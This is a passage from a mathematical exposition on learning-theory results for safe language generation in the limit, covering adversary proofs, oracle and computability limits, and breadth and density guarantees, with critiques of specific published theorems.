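The strict learner fails on the collection of N and the Fₘ. The adversary picks N as K and begins as if H were F₁. The even numbers would then be safe, so the learner must eventually output a string. The adversary then plays as if H were F₂, waits for another string, moves on to F₃, and so on. In each stage it also reveals a few more positive integers with label 1 and a few more elements of the current Fₘ with label 0. If the learner stops producing strings in some stage, it fails when H is that Fₘ. If the stages go on forever,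 H is N, and the learner has output strings infinitely often when only ⊥ was right.

The proof needs infinite differences only between L and the candidates contained in it. It therefore also rules out strict safe generation for the earlier collection of N and the Eₘ, even though E₁ and E₃ differ only in the number 3. Each Eₘ lacks infinitely many of the numbers in N, so strict safe generation would require N to have a tell-tale, and it has none.

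### Impossible even with infinitely many safe strings

The failures of strict safe generation so far occur because a learner cannot tell when the whole target language is harmful, a case that a designer might reasonably ignore. However, even the relaxed version is impossible for at least one pair of lists, and the targets on which the learner fails there all have infinitely many safe strings.

Let one candidate for K be N, and one candidate for H be the set of positive even numbers. With this pair, the safe strings are the odd numbers. The lists also contain decoys, which look like the true languages for as long as the adversary wants. For each positive integer m, let

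- Kₘ contain the numbers 1, …, m and all the positive multiples of 4, and
- Hₘ contain the even numbers up to m and all the positive numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 4.

For example, K₄ is {1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 12, 16, …} and H₄ is {2, 4, 6, 10, 14, …}. If K₄ is the target language and H₄ is the harmful one, the safe strings are 1, 3, 8, 12, 16 and so on. In general, Kₘ∖Hₘ contains all the multiples of 4 above m.

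The difficulty lies in what the learner can say about large numbers:

| A number above m that is | Safe for K = N and H = the even numbers? | Safe for K = Kₘ and H = Hₘ? |
|---|---|---|
| odd | yes | no, because it is outside Kₘ |
| a multiple of 4 | no, because it is harmful | yes |
| even but not a multiple of 4 | no, because it is harmful | no, because it is harmful and outside Kₘ |

No number above m is safe in both cases, so the learner must eventually commit to one case. The adversary can make it commit to the decoys infinitely often.

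The adversary starts with some m and plays as if the pair were Kₘ and Hₘ. It first reveals 1, …, m with label 1 and the even numbers up to m with label 0. It then alternates between multiples of 4 with label 1 and numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 4 with label 0. If it continued forever, it would present Kₘ and Hₘ completely, so a successful learner must eventually output an unseen string of Kₘ∖Hₘ. This string has to be a multiple of 4, because the adversary has already revealed all the odd numbers up to m.

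As soon as the learner outputs such a multiple, the adversary picks a new m that is larger than the old one and at least as large as every number revealed so far. All the examples are consistent with the new Kₘ and Hₘ, because Kₘ contains every number up to m and Hₘ contains every even number up to m. The adversary then plays as if the new Kₘ and Hₘ were the true pair, and waits for the learner to output another unseen multiple of 4.

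If the learner never does so in some stage, the adversary stays in that stage forever, and the learner fails on the current Kₘ and Hₘ. Otherwise the stages never end, m grows without limit, and the adversary reveals every positive integer with label 1 and every even number with label 0. This is a complete presentation of N and the even numbers. But the learner has output a multiple of 4 in every stage, and all of these are harmful, so it fails in this case too.

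Suppose the adversary begins with m = 4. It reveals 1, 2, 3 and 4 with label 1, and also reveals 2 and 4 with label 0. It then reveals 8 (label 1), 6 (label 0), 12 (label 1) and 10 (label 0). If the learner now outputs 16, which is safe for K₄ and H₄, the adversary moves to m = 12. It reveals 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 11 with label 1 and then 8 and 12 with label 0, which rules out H₄. Although 8 and 12 are harmful, every multiple of 4 above 12 is safe if the pair is K₁₂ and H₁₂.

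A learner that responds to this by switching permanently to odd numbers is safe if K is N. But if K is K₁₂, every odd number above 11 is invalid, and no example will reveal the error. For example, the adversary never labels 13, because 13 is in neither K₁₂ nor H₁₂.

The learner fails only because it knows neither language. If it knew that K was N, it could output odd numbers, which no candidate for H contains. If it knew that K was some Kₘ, it could output multiples of 4 larger than any number it had seen. These are eventually safe if H is one of the decoys. If H is the set of even numbers, only finitely many safe strings exist, so the relaxed version allows any output. Knowing H would also be enough, because the learner could output large multiples of 4 if H was a decoy and odd numbers if H was the set of even numbers.

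Letting the learner keep making occasional errors does not help much either. If we count every output that is not an unseen safe string as an error and measure the long-run error rate, as Panigrahi and colleagues do for hallucinations, no learner can guarantee a rate below one half on these lists.

To prove this, suppose a learner guarantees an error rate of β. In each stage, the adversary waits until at most about a β share of the outputs are errors for the current Kₘ and Hₘ. It also waits until the outputs from before the stage and from the stage's opening rounds are a negligible share of the total. At least about 1 − β of all outputs are then multiples of 4. If there are infinitely many stages, those outputs are all harmful, and the error rate for N and the even numbers is at least 1 − β. So β must be at least 1 − β, and therefore at least one half.

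A learner achieves exactly this rate by alternating between odd numbers and multiples of 4, always choosing one larger than any number it has seen. For every pair on the lists with infinitely many safe strings, at least one of these two sequences eventually contains only safe strings, so in the long run at most half of the learner's outputs are errors.

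## Which knowledge or assumptions make safe generation possible

On the decoy lists, a learner that knows neither K nor H cannot guarantee an error rate below one half. Guaranteeing a lower rate requires extra information about the languages. Anastasopoulos and colleagues consider several kinds: lists from which a learner can identify both languages, an oracle that compares languages, lists on which every pair leaves infinitely many safe strings, and targets with only finitely many harmful strings. Whether each kind helps depends on whether the learner must be a computer program and whether it must output ⊥ when only finitely many strings are safe.

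### When the learner can identify both languages

If both lists satisfy Angluin's condition, the learner can identify K and H separately, as it did for safe identification. With unlimited computing power, nothing else is needed. The learner works out whether K∖H is infinite, and outputs an unseen string from it if so and ⊥ if not. (Mansouri and colleagues likewise use "identifiable in the limit" without requiring the learner to be computable.)

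Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that a computer program can't carry out the last step. Their Theorem 6.1 states that no program can decide, for every pair of infinite sets X₁ and X₂, whether X₁∖X₂ is empty. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program T eventually stops on a given input s. No program can do this in general. Let X₁ be the natural numbers including 0. Let X₂ be the same set if T stops on s, and the same set without 0 if T runs forever. Then X₁∖X₂ is empty exactly when T stops on s, so a program that could decide whether X₁∖X₂ is empty would solve the halting problem. From this they conclude, in Corollary 6.1, that there are identifiable lists on which no algorithm can generate safely.

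I don't think the corollary follows.

The difference in this proof is either empty or {0}. Both are finite, so ⊥ is the right output, and a learner that always outputs ⊥ succeeds on all these instances without knowing whether T stops. The learner could also find out whether T stops by asking its membership oracle whether 0 is in X₂. This second problem is easy to fix by letting X₂ omit the number n if T stops at exactly step n, but the difference would still be finite, with at most one string.

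Undecidability by itself also does not rule out success in the limit. A learner can guess that a set difference is empty until it finds a string in the difference. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, though the learner may never be able to confirm this.

What a strict learner has to tell apart are finite and infinite differences, and no program can do this even in the limit. To see why, number all computer programs, and let the strings be pairs (p, n), where p is the number of a program and n is a positive integer. For each program p:

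- Kₚ contains all the pairs (p, n).
- Hₚ contains (p, n) for every even n. It also contains (p, 2s + 1), for each s ≥ 1, unless program p prints a symbol at its step s. It does not contain (p, 1).

A program can decide whether a string belongs to any of these languages by running program p for s steps. A single string reveals p, so both lists are as easy to identify as possible. But Kₚ∖Hₚ is infinite exactly when p prints infinitely many symbols.

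Now suppose some computable learner achieves strict safe generation on these lists. We write a program p that can use its own number, which a standard theorem of computability theory allows. Round by round, p presents Kₚ and Hₚ to the learner and prints a symbol whenever the learner outputs ⊥. If the learner settles on ⊥, p prints forever, so there are infinitely many safe strings and ⊥ is wrong. If the learner settles on producing strings, p stops printing, so there are only finitely many safe strings and the learner should have output ⊥. Both cases contradict the assumption, so Corollary 6.1 holds for computable learners, but for a different reason than the one its proof gives.

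### An oracle for empty differences

Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that a set-difference oracle is not enough for strict safe generation if the lists are not assumed to be identifiable (Theorem 6.2). The oracle tells the learner whether the difference between two sets is empty.

The proof applies to any two lists that meet two conditions. First, some candidate K* lies inside some candidate H*, so this pair has no safe strings. Second, for any finite samples from K* and H*, the lists also contain a smaller K′ and a smaller H′ that fit the samples and have an infinite difference K′∖H′. The learner therefore can't rule out that infinitely many safe strings exist, however much the adversary has revealed.

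For example, let the candidates for K be N and every Eₘ, and the candidates for H be N and every Oₘ. If K and H are both N, every string is harmful. But any sample of numbers up to m is also consistent with K = Eₘ and H = Oₘ, and in that case the safe strings, Eₘ∖Oₘ, are the even numbers above m.

The adversary starts as if the pair were E₁ and O₁. It reveals 1 with both labels, then even numbers with label 1 and odd numbers with label 0. The learner must eventually output an even number, say 10. The adversary then picks an m larger than every number revealed so far, reveals all the numbers up to m with both labels, and continues as if the pair were Eₘ and Oₘ. Each time the learner outputs another safe string, the adversary repeats this with a larger m. If the learner stops producing safe strings at some stage, the adversary keeps the current pair and the learner fails on it. Otherwise the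 adversary reveals every positive integer with both labels, so K and H are both N, and the learner has output strings infinitely often when ⊥ was the only correct output.

The oracle correctly answers that N∖N is empty and that Eₘ∖Oₘ is not. But like the comparisons in the proof of Theorem 5.1, these answers depend only on the lists, so they don't help the learner determine which pair the adversary picked. The obstacle in Theorem 6.2 is therefore a lack of information, whereas the one in the previous subsection was computational.

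*Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar limit on how much a proof checker can help a learner that generates mathematics. The learner sees examples of valuable theorems and can ask the checker whether any given statement is valid. If two candidate sets of valuable theorems belong to the same formal system, the checker gives the same answers for both, so it can't help the learner decide between them.

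The failure in Theorem 6.2 depends on the requirement to output ⊥. In the relaxed version, a learner can succeed on the lists of N, the Eₘ and the Oₘ by always outputting an even number larger than any it has seen. Every candidate for K contains that number. If H is some Oₘ, the number eventually exceeds m and is safe. If H is N, there are no safe strings, so any output is allowed.

### Combining identification with the oracle

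Anastasopoulos and colleagues remark that a learner can generate safely if it has the set-difference oracle and both lists are identifiable. They call this trivial and give no proof. The claim is true, provided the learner sends the oracle the right query.

The oracle helps with identification because the learner can use it to check whether one candidate language lies inside another. In round t, the learner looks at the first t languages on a list and names the first one that is consistent and does not properly contain another consistent one. Any language listed before K that lacks some string of K eventually becomes inconsistent, and any that properly contains K is passed over because K is consistent and smaller. Once the learner has seen K's tell-tale, no consistent language lies properly inside K, so the learner names K from then on. It identifies H in the same way.

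A learner that knows whether K∖H is empty may still search forever for an unseen safe string. Suppose K is N and H is N∖{7}, so that 7 is the only safe string. The learner will at first search for a safe string and find 7. Once the adversary has revealed 7, K∖H is still nonempty, but no unseen safe string remains, so the search never ends.

The learner should instead check whether K∖(H ∪ Sₜ) is empty, where Sₜ is the set of strings revealed so far. If it is empty, the learner outputs ⊥. Otherwise, the learner searches the set for a string and is certain to find one. Suppose both guesses are now right. If K∖H is infinite, removing finitely many strings never empties it, so the learner always outputs an unseen safe string. If K∖H is finite, the adversary eventually reveals all of it, and the learner outputs ⊥ from then on.

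Anastasopoulos and colleagues define the oracle to accept any two infinite sets, so it allows this question. An oracle that compared only listed languages would not be enough. On the lists built from computer programs, (p, 1) is always safe, and Kₚ shares no strings with the harmful language of any other program. The difference is therefore never empty, and the oracle would give the same answer for every K and H. Comparing languages within a list would not help either, because different languages on the same list share no strings.

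### When every pair leaves infinitely many safe strings

A designer might be able to guarantee that K∖H is infinite for every candidate K and every candidate H. The generator then never needs to output ⊥, and by Theorem 6.3, safe generation is always possible, even if neither list is identifiable.

The proof combines a small guess K′ for K with a large guess H′ for H. If K′ lies inside K and H′ contains H, then every string in K′∖H′ is also in K∖H, so both guesses can be wrong forever without making any output unsafe.

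For K′, the learner uses the last critical language, as in *Language Generation in the Limit*, which lies inside K from some round on. For H′, the learner can take the first candidate on the list that contains every string labeled 0 so far. From some round on, this is either H or an earlier language that contains H. An ordinary generator can get stuck on a language that is too large, but an H′ that is too large is harmless here.

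The learner then outputs an unseen string of K′∖H′, which always exists because every set difference is infinite. A membership oracle is enough for this. The learner searches with a rising cutoff m, as in ordinary generation, but the string it finds must also lie outside H′.

Suppose, for example, that the candidates for K are N, E₁, E₃, E₅ and so on, and the candidates for H are the multiples of 4, the multiples of 3, and then the multiples of 5, 6, 7 and so on. For every n from 3 up, infinitely many even numbers are not multiples of n, so all the differences are infinite. But no number above 2 is safe for every pair, because each is a multiple of itself. Let K be N and let H be the multiples of 6:

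| Round | Adversary reveals | Label | Guess for K | Guess for H | Output | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | N | multiples of 4 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | E₁ | multiples of 4 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | E₁ | multiples of 4 | 6 | no |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | E₁ | multiples of 3 | 4 | yes |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | E₃ | multiples of 3 | 4 | yes |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | E₃ | multiples of 3 | 8 | yes |

The guess for H never changes after round 4, because every multiple of 6 is also a multiple of 3. The learner therefore never outputs 9 or 15, although both are safe.

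Anastasopoulos and colleagues describe H′ as the largest consistent candidate, but this rule needs a tie-break. After round 2, for example, the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 4 both fit the examples, and neither set contains the other. Choosing the first consistent candidate avoids the problem.

If some differences are finite, the same caution can leave the learner with no string to output. Let the candidates for K again be N and the languages Eₘ, but let the only candidate for H be the set of positive even numbers. If K is N and the adversary reveals its strings in increasing order, the small guess for K is always some Eₘ. But Eₘ∖H contains only the odd numbers up to m, which the adversary has already revealed. The learner finds no unseen safe string, although every odd number is safe. Anastasopoulos and colleagues point out this danger and note that such a learner might output ⊥.

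### When only finitely many strings of the target are harmful

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also state, without proof, that safe generation is tractable if K∩H is finite, even though H is infinite. In the relaxed version, an ordinary generator is enough, and it can ignore the strings labeled 0. The adversary must reveal every string of K with label 1, including the finitely many harmful ones, so after some round it has revealed all the harmful strings in K. Every unseen string of K is then safe, and an ordinary generator eventually outputs only unseen strings of K.

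If every pair on the lists has a finite overlap, this learner also meets the strict definition, because K∖H is always infinite and ⊥ is never required. This can fail if the lists also include pairs with finitely many safe strings. Suppose K is the set of positive even numbers, and H is either N or some Oₘ. The only even numbers in each Oₘ are those up to m, so its overlap with K is finite, but N contains all of K. The adversary can play as if H were O₁ until the learner produces a safe string, then switch to a larger m and repeat. If this process never ends, H is N, and a strict learner has failed by producing strings infinitely often.

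In the proof for the finite case, the learner never has to recognize a harmful string that it hasn't seen. It becomes safe only when the examples include every harmful string in K, and the adversary can postpone the last of them for as long as it likes. Anastasopoulos and colleagues take the finite case as a sign that narrow definitions of safety are achievable in practice, but the proof gives less reason for optimism. They add that a finite overlap doesn't guarantee an efficient algorithm.

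### Knowing one of the two languages

On the decoy lists, knowing either language would be enough for the relaxed version. The next table covers the general case, for learners with unlimited computing power. "Possible" means possible for every countable list of candidates, and "impossible" means that for some lists, no learner succeeds.

| What the learner does not know | If ⊥ is required | If ⊥ is not required |
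|---|---|---|
| K only | impossible | possible |
| H only | impossible | possible |
| Both K and H | impossible | impossible |

The languages N and Eₘ are enough to prove the first entry if ⊥ is required. Suppose the learner knows that H is the set of positive even numbers and that K is either N or some Eₘ. N has infinitely many safe strings, but each Eₘ has only finitely many. The adversary plays as if K were E₁ until the learner outputs ⊥, then as if K were E₃ until it outputs ⊥ again, and continues in this way. If this goes on forever, K is N, and the learner has output ⊥ infinitely often when it should have been producing odd numbers.

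The second entry follows from the earlier argument with N and the languages Fₘ, in which K is always N and only H varies. That argument also gives a shorter proof of Theorem 6.2. The entry for two unknown languages follows from either example, because a list can contain just one candidate.

If a learner knows H and does not have to output ⊥, it can reduce the problem to ordinary generation. It removes H from every candidate for K and keeps the infinite results. Because it knows H, it can also discard every example that lies in H, so the remaining strings labeled 1 enumerate K∖H. If K∖H is infinite, it is on the new list, and the critical-language algorithm generates from it. If K∖H is finite, any output is allowed. In the example where caution failed, this learner drops every Eₘ and produces odd numbers.

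A learner that knows K can use the first candidate H′ on the list that contains every string labeled 0 so far and for which K∖H′ is infinite. If K∖H is infinite, H itself meets both conditions. By the same reasoning as for Theorem 6.3, the learner then eventually settles on H or an earlier language that contains H, so every string in K∖H′ is safe.

The last entry, for two unknown languages without the duty to output ⊥, comes from the decoy lists.

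The two positive entries require unlimited computing power. On the lists built from computer programs, a computable learner fails even at the relaxed version, although it learns both languages from two examples. To show this, we write a program that repeats three steps forever: it reveals every string that is safe so far, waits for the learner's output, and then prints at a step that makes some other string safe. This produces infinitely many safe strings, but none of the outputs the program waits for is an unseen safe string. This problem does not arise when the differences between all pairs are infinite, because every search for a safe string then ends.

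The learner doesn't have to know H in advance. Suppose it has a perfect detector of harmful text, so it can check whether any given string is in the true H. By checking every string in turn, it gets the equivalent of Gold's informant for H, and can identify H in the limit from any countable list of candidates. It then proceeds as if it had known H from the start. The set-difference oracle can't replace such a detector, because it answers questions about the candidates, not about the language the adversary picked. Even a perfect detector isn't enough to determine when to output ⊥, since that also depends on K.

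### Whether broad definitions of harm cause the difficulty

Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is an overly broad class of harmful languages, whose overlap with K may be large or even include all of K. They suggest that in an easy case, H might be all strings that contain the word "bomb".

That example is easy because the learner knows exactly what the ban covers, not because the overlap is small. If K is English, infinitely many of its sentences contain the banned word. A much broader ban would be just as easy to obey in the relaxed version if the learner knew it equally well. If every candidate for H contained every candidate for K, even strict safe generation would be trivial, since ⊥ would always be the correct output.

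A broader definition of harm can make an impossible task possible. On the decoy lists, every candidate for H consists of even numbers. If the designer declares all even numbers harmful, the learner knows H and succeeds in the relaxed version by producing odd numbers. But when K is one of the decoys Kₘ, the new definition also bans the large multiples of 4, which used to be safe. Only finitely many safe strings remain, so the relaxed version no longer places any requirement on the learner, and the odd numbers it produces may be invalid.

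The conclusion fits the strict version better. With all even numbers banned, a strict learner must output ⊥ if K is a decoy and odd numbers if K is N, and the adversary can prevent it from settling on either. The broader ban leaves some targets with only finitely many safe strings, and the learner can't reliably recognize those targets.

Banning a single word can cause the same problem. If we replace the even numbers in the languages N and Eₘ with strings that contain "bomb", and the odd numbers with strings that don't, each Eₘ has only finitely many strings without the word. A strict learner then fails even with perfect knowledge of the ban. By Theorem 6.3, it would succeed if every candidate for K had infinitely many strings without the word.

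## Avoiding invalid strings while covering the whole language

Several of the safe learners in the last section succeeded by leaving out some safe strings. An ordinary generator, which has a single target language K and no harmful one, can likewise leave out valid strings, because generation in the limit sets no minimum for how much of K the outputs must cover.

### How the critical-language learner retreats

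For each positive integer m, let Pₘ contain the numbers 1, …, m and all positive multiples of 2ᵐ. So P₁ is {1, 2, 4, 6, …} and P₃ is {1, 2, 3, 8, 16, 24, …}. Suppose the list is N, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and the target is N. The adversary reveals 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on.

| Round | Adversary reveals | Last critical language | Share of large numbers in it | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | N | all | 2 |
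| 2 | 1 | P₁ | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | P₂ | 1/4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | P₃ | 1/8 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | P₄ | 1/16 | 16 |
| 6 | 5 | P₅ | 1/32 | 32 |

Every output is valid, because the target contains all positive integers. But the learner produces only powers of 2, so it outputs 19 of the first million numbers. It moves to a sparser language in each round because that language also fits the examples and might be the target.

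Kalavasis and colleagues compare this behavior to mode collapse, in which a trained generator produces only a narrow range of outputs. As an extreme case, they mention a language model that only outputs "I am a language model" and therefore never hallucinates. Researchers first studied mode collapse in generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model.

### Three definitions of coverage

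To define full coverage, we let the learner output an infinite set of strings in each round, as in certifiable generation. The first two definitions come from Kalavasis and colleagues, and the third comes from *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024).

- Exact breadth: from some round on, the output set consists of all the strings of K that the adversary has not revealed, and nothing else.
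- Approximate breadth: from some round on, the output set lies inside K and misses only finitely many of its strings.
- Exhaustive generation: the learner outputs an ordered list in each round. From some round on, the list contains at most finitely many strings outside K. Together with the examples so far and the first entry of every earlier list, it also covers all of K.

The third definition describes a learner that could stop reading examples and work through its current list. Unlike approximate breadth, this definition allows a few invalid strings in the list. But the learner may omit a string of K only if that string has already appeared as an example or as the first entry of an earlier list.

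### Exact breadth gives an identifier

A learner that identifies K can achieve exact breadth by outputting K minus the examples seen so far. Conversely, we can turn any learner with exact breadth into an identifier. In each round, we add the examples back to the learner's output set and name the first language on the list that equals the result. From some round on, the output set is K minus the examples, so the result is K and the identifier names it.

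Every language in the collection then has a tell-tale, by the converse of Angluin's theorem. A learner with unlimited computing power can therefore achieve exact breadth for a countable collection if and only if the collection satisfies Angluin's condition.

In round t, a computer program can make the comparison on the first t strings of the universe, as in safe identification. The program must be able to decide whether a given string belongs to the learner's output set. That may be impossible if it can only sample from the set, because a string that hasn't appeared in a million samples may still appear later.

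The original theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues assumed that this question is decidable. Charikar and Pabbaraju first proved a result without this assumption, but only for one collection. They then extended it to every countable collection without tell-tales, and *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) independently did the same. Both extensions use an adversary that reacts to the learner. The shorter argument above also needs no assumption about the learner, because the converse of Angluin's theorem holds even for identifiers that no program can compute.

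Suppose the identifier is run on the collection of N and the languages N∖{i}. The adversary begins as if the target were N∖{1} and reveals 2, 3, 4 and so on. A learner with exact breadth must at some point output all the unrevealed numbers except 1. Suppose this happens when the adversary has reached 10. The output set is then {11, 12, 13, …}. The identifier adds the revealed numbers 2, …, 10 and names N∖{1}.

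The adversary now reveals 1, skips 11 and continues with 12, 13 and so on, as if the target were N∖{11}. The learner must eventually drop 11 from its set, and the identifier then outputs N∖{11}. The adversary then reveals 11, skips the next unrevealed number, and repeats the process.

One invalid or missing string is enough to rule out exact breadth. If the learner never drops the skipped number, its output set always contains an invalid string. If it drops the skipped number every time, the adversary ends up revealing all of N, so the learner has left out a valid string infinitely often.

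The same identifier works for any property that an output set can have for only one candidate language at a time. Kalavasis and colleagues call this uniqueness and give unambiguous generation as an example. In unambiguous generation, the output set may contain some invalid strings and miss some valid ones, but it must differ from K in fewer strings than from any other candidate. Another example is a hallucination rate that is strictly lower for K than for every other candidate. A learner can guarantee such properties only if the collection satisfies Angluin's condition.

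### Missing only finitely many strings

Approximate breadth is easy to achieve on the collection for which exact breadth is impossible. In round t, the learner outputs every number above t that has not yet been revealed. If the target is N∖{i}, this set is valid from round i on, and in every round it misses at most finitely many numbers.

The learner can generate exhaustively by outputting the list t, t + 1, t + 2, … in round t. The first entries of its lists are 1, 2, 3 and so on, so at most one of them is invalid. Charikar and Pabbaraju use a version of this collection with all the integers to show that exhaustive generation is possible for some collections that no learner can identify.

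The two papers show that a countable collection allows exhaustive generation exactly when it satisfies a weaker form of Angluin's condition. Every language L in the collection must have a finite subset T such that any candidate that contains T and is a proper subset of L lacks only finitely many strings of L. Kalavasis and colleagues show that the same condition is necessary and sufficient for approximate breadth.

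The condition is sufficient for approximate breadth because, when it holds, the critical-language learner can achieve approximate breadth by outputting all the unseen strings of the last critical language. Once K is critical, the last critical language is a subset of K that contains all the examples. Once the examples also include the set T for K, this language lacks at most finitely many strings of K. If T is a full tell-tale, the language must be K itself, so the learner achieves exact breadth. The same learner therefore achieves the best result the collection allows, whether that is exact breadth, approximate breadth or only an infinite set of valid strings, and it works the same way in each case.

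This also explains the retreat in the first table. Any finite sample from N is contained in some Pₘ that lacks infinitely many numbers, so the collection consisting of N and all the Pₘ fails the weak condition.

The learner just described must be able to check whether one language is contained in another. Kalavasis and colleagues also give a learner that needs only the membership oracle and a procedure that lists the sets T. This second learner may settle on a language that has finitely many extra strings. To exclude them, it leaves the first t strings of the universe out of its output in round t.

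The weak condition is also necessary. Suppose some language L has no such set T. The adversary picks a candidate L′ inside L that contains all the examples so far and lacks infinitely many strings of L. It reveals strings of L′ until the learner has approximate breadth for L′. The learner's output set then lies inside L′, so it misses infinitely many strings of L. The adversary reveals the first string of L it has not yet shown and repeats with a new L′. If some stage never ends, the learner fails on that L′. If every stage ends, the target is L, and at infinitely many steps the learner's output set misses infinitely many strings of L.

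Exhaustive generation fails for the same reason. The list may contain finitely many strings outside L′, and the examples and earlier outputs add only finitely many more, so together they can't cover the infinitely many strings in L that are not in L′.

Charikar and Pabbaraju apply this argument to the collection containing the set of all integers and the sets {i, i + 1, i + 2, …} for each integer i. Valid generation is easy here, because after a single example every larger integer is certain to be valid. But exhaustive generation is impossible, even for a randomized learner that only has to meet the definition with probability above one half in each late round.

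Kalavasis and colleagues classify how much of K an output set can cover and how many invalid strings it contains. The entries in this table are the collections for which each combination is possible:

| The output set | No invalid strings | Finitely many invalid strings allowed | Infinitely many allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses nothing in K | Angluin's condition | weak condition | every countable collection |
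| Misses finitely many strings | weak condition | weak condition | every countable collection |
| Contains infinitely many strings of K | every countable collection | every countable collection | every countable collection |

For every countable collection of languages, a learner can generate only valid strings in the limit. Requiring it to also cover the whole language makes the task as hard as identifying the language in the limit. Allowing the learner to miss finitely many strings helps with some collections, but even the regular languages fail the weaker condition that this requires.

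Allowing finitely many invalid strings can also make full coverage possible. For the collection containing N and the sets N∖{i}, a learner that always outputs all of N misses nothing and includes at most one invalid string. The last column is less useful, because a learner can satisfy it by outputting the entire universe. If the output set must also be valid and eventually stop changing, approximate breadth is as hard as exact breadth.

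### Covering a fixed share

These definitions treat every finite omission alike. A learner can miss the trillion most common strings and still have approximate breadth, while one that produces only every second string of K does not. Density is a finer measure. We put the strings of K in a fixed order, for example by importance, and take the share of the first n strings that the learner ever outputs. The lower density is the limit inferior of this share, which is the lowest value that the share keeps coming arbitrarily close to as n grows. The learner again outputs one string per round and may not repeat itself or the examples.

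The original critical-language algorithm has density 0 on some targets. But in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) report their earlier theorem that another algorithm is eventually valid and has lower density at least 1/2 for every target in every countable collection.

No learner can guarantee a density above 1/2, even if it knows K. The adversary can always reveal the first string of K that neither player has used, which leaves at most about half for the learner. The adversary must also reveal the learner's outputs eventually, but it can do this so rarely that the density doesn't change. If the learner produces C outputs per example, the limit is C/(C + 1), which is 90% for nine outputs.

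A simple rule achieves 1/2 on N and the languages Eₘ, although this collection fails the weak condition. When the adversary reveals a new odd number, the learner outputs the smallest odd number that neither player has used. In every other round, it outputs the smallest unused even number.

Each time the adversary reveals an unused odd number, the learner outputs another, and likewise for even numbers. If the target is Eₘ, the adversary can reveal only (m + 1)/2 odd numbers, so the learner makes at most that many errors. If the target is N, every output is valid. In both cases, this matching ensures that the learner outputs at least half of any initial stretch of the target, apart from a bounded number of strings.

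Under this rule, the learner risks one invalid string each time it sees new evidence that the target is larger. If the target is some Eₘ, that evidence runs out and the errors stop. A learner that guarded permanently against every Eₘ would instead end up generating only even numbers.

### Large gaps in the coverage

A set can have high density and still have large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei give the example of all positive integers except the intervals from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k, for every k. The gaps grow without limit, but their share of the first n numbers approaches zero as n grows, so the density is 1.

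The lower Banach density measures the smallest share covered in any sufficiently long interval, wherever it lies, and is 0 in this example. Kleinberg and Wei motivate it with embeddings, which represent texts as points so that similar texts lie close together. A large gap in coverage would then correspond to a topic or style that the learner hardly ever produces.

A learner cannot always achieve 1/2 on this measure. Kleinberg and Wei prove that, for some countable collections, every learner that eventually produces only valid strings must omit almost all the strings in arbitrarily large regions of the target language.

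Whether this happens depends on which candidates contain which others. First, we remove from the collection every language that has a tell-tale. With fewer languages left, some of the remaining ones may now have a tell-tale, so we remove those too, and continue. A language that is removed after finitely many steps has finite Cantor–Bendixson rank, a notion from topology. In the collection of N and the Eₘ, the first step removes every Eₘ and the second removes N.

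*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) shows that the best possible Banach density is 1/2 for every target of finite rank, if the strings lie on a line. For other targets, it gives an exact formula based on chains of ever smaller candidates, K ⊃ L₁ ⊃ L₂ ⊃ …. Such a chain divides K into layers. Each layer contains the strings that drop out at one step, except the last, which contains the strings that are in every candidate.

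The adversary can claim the first string in each layer, so in a given interval the learner can get at most half of each layer's strings, rounded down. If 20 strings form two layers of ten, the learner can get ten of them. With four layers of five it can get eight, and with 20 layers of one string each it gets none. The odd and even numbers served as two layers in the rule above, where the learner loses at most one string per interval to rounding.

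The best possible value can be any number from 0 to 1/2, depending on the collection and the target. A single learner can achieve the best value for every target at once. This is no longer true if strings are points with two or more coordinates and the learner must cover every large box instead of every long interval. A learner that achieves the best value for one target may then have to do worse on another, so its designer has to choose which targets matter most.

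In two or more dimensions, a learner may have Banach density 0 even if it knows the target, because some huge boxes contain very few of the target's strings. If we ignore such boxes, one learner can achieve a density as close to 1/2 as we like on all targets of finite rank, though it can't always reach 1/2 exactly.

### Deadlines and rare errors

The density of 1/2 counts a string however late the learner outputs it. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, give the nth string of K a deadline, round D(n), and count the string only if the learner outputs it by then. The deadlines are meant to favor learners that produce simpler or more plausible strings first, such as short programs in a coding task.

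With deadlines, no eventually valid learner can guarantee a positive density, however late the deadlines are. For example, suppose the collection consists of N and the languages Pₘ, and the adversary first plays as if the target were some Pₘ. The learner makes only finitely many errors on Pₘ, so almost all its outputs eventually lie in Pₘ.

The adversary waits until the deadlines of the first n numbers have passed, where n is large enough to make those errors and the numbers 1, …, m a negligible fraction of n. By then, the learner has output at most about 1/2ᵐ of the first n numbers on time. The adversary then reveals the numbers it has skipped, moves to a larger m and repeats. The target is therefore N, and the share that the learner has output on time at the end of each stage falls toward 0.

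Ganju and colleagues avoid this result by allowing the errors to continue, as long as the hallucination rate tends to 0. If D(n) grows faster than any multiple of n, a randomized learner can then achieve a density of 1/2 on time. Their construction converts any learner with a guaranteed density into one that meets the deadlines, and they apply it to Kleinberg and Wei's half-density learner.

The deadlines also determine how rare the errors can be. If D(n) = n², about √t deadlines have passed by round t. A learner whose hallucination rate falls faster than 1/√t cannot guarantee a positive density on time, but any rate that tends to 0 more slowly is enough to guarantee a density of 1/2. After a million rounds, 1/√t is 0.1%, which corresponds to about 1,000 errors. If D(n) = 10n, one deadline passes every ten rounds, so the threshold is a constant share of the outputs. Any hallucination rate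 that tends to 0 is then too low, and the density on time falls to 0 in the worst case.

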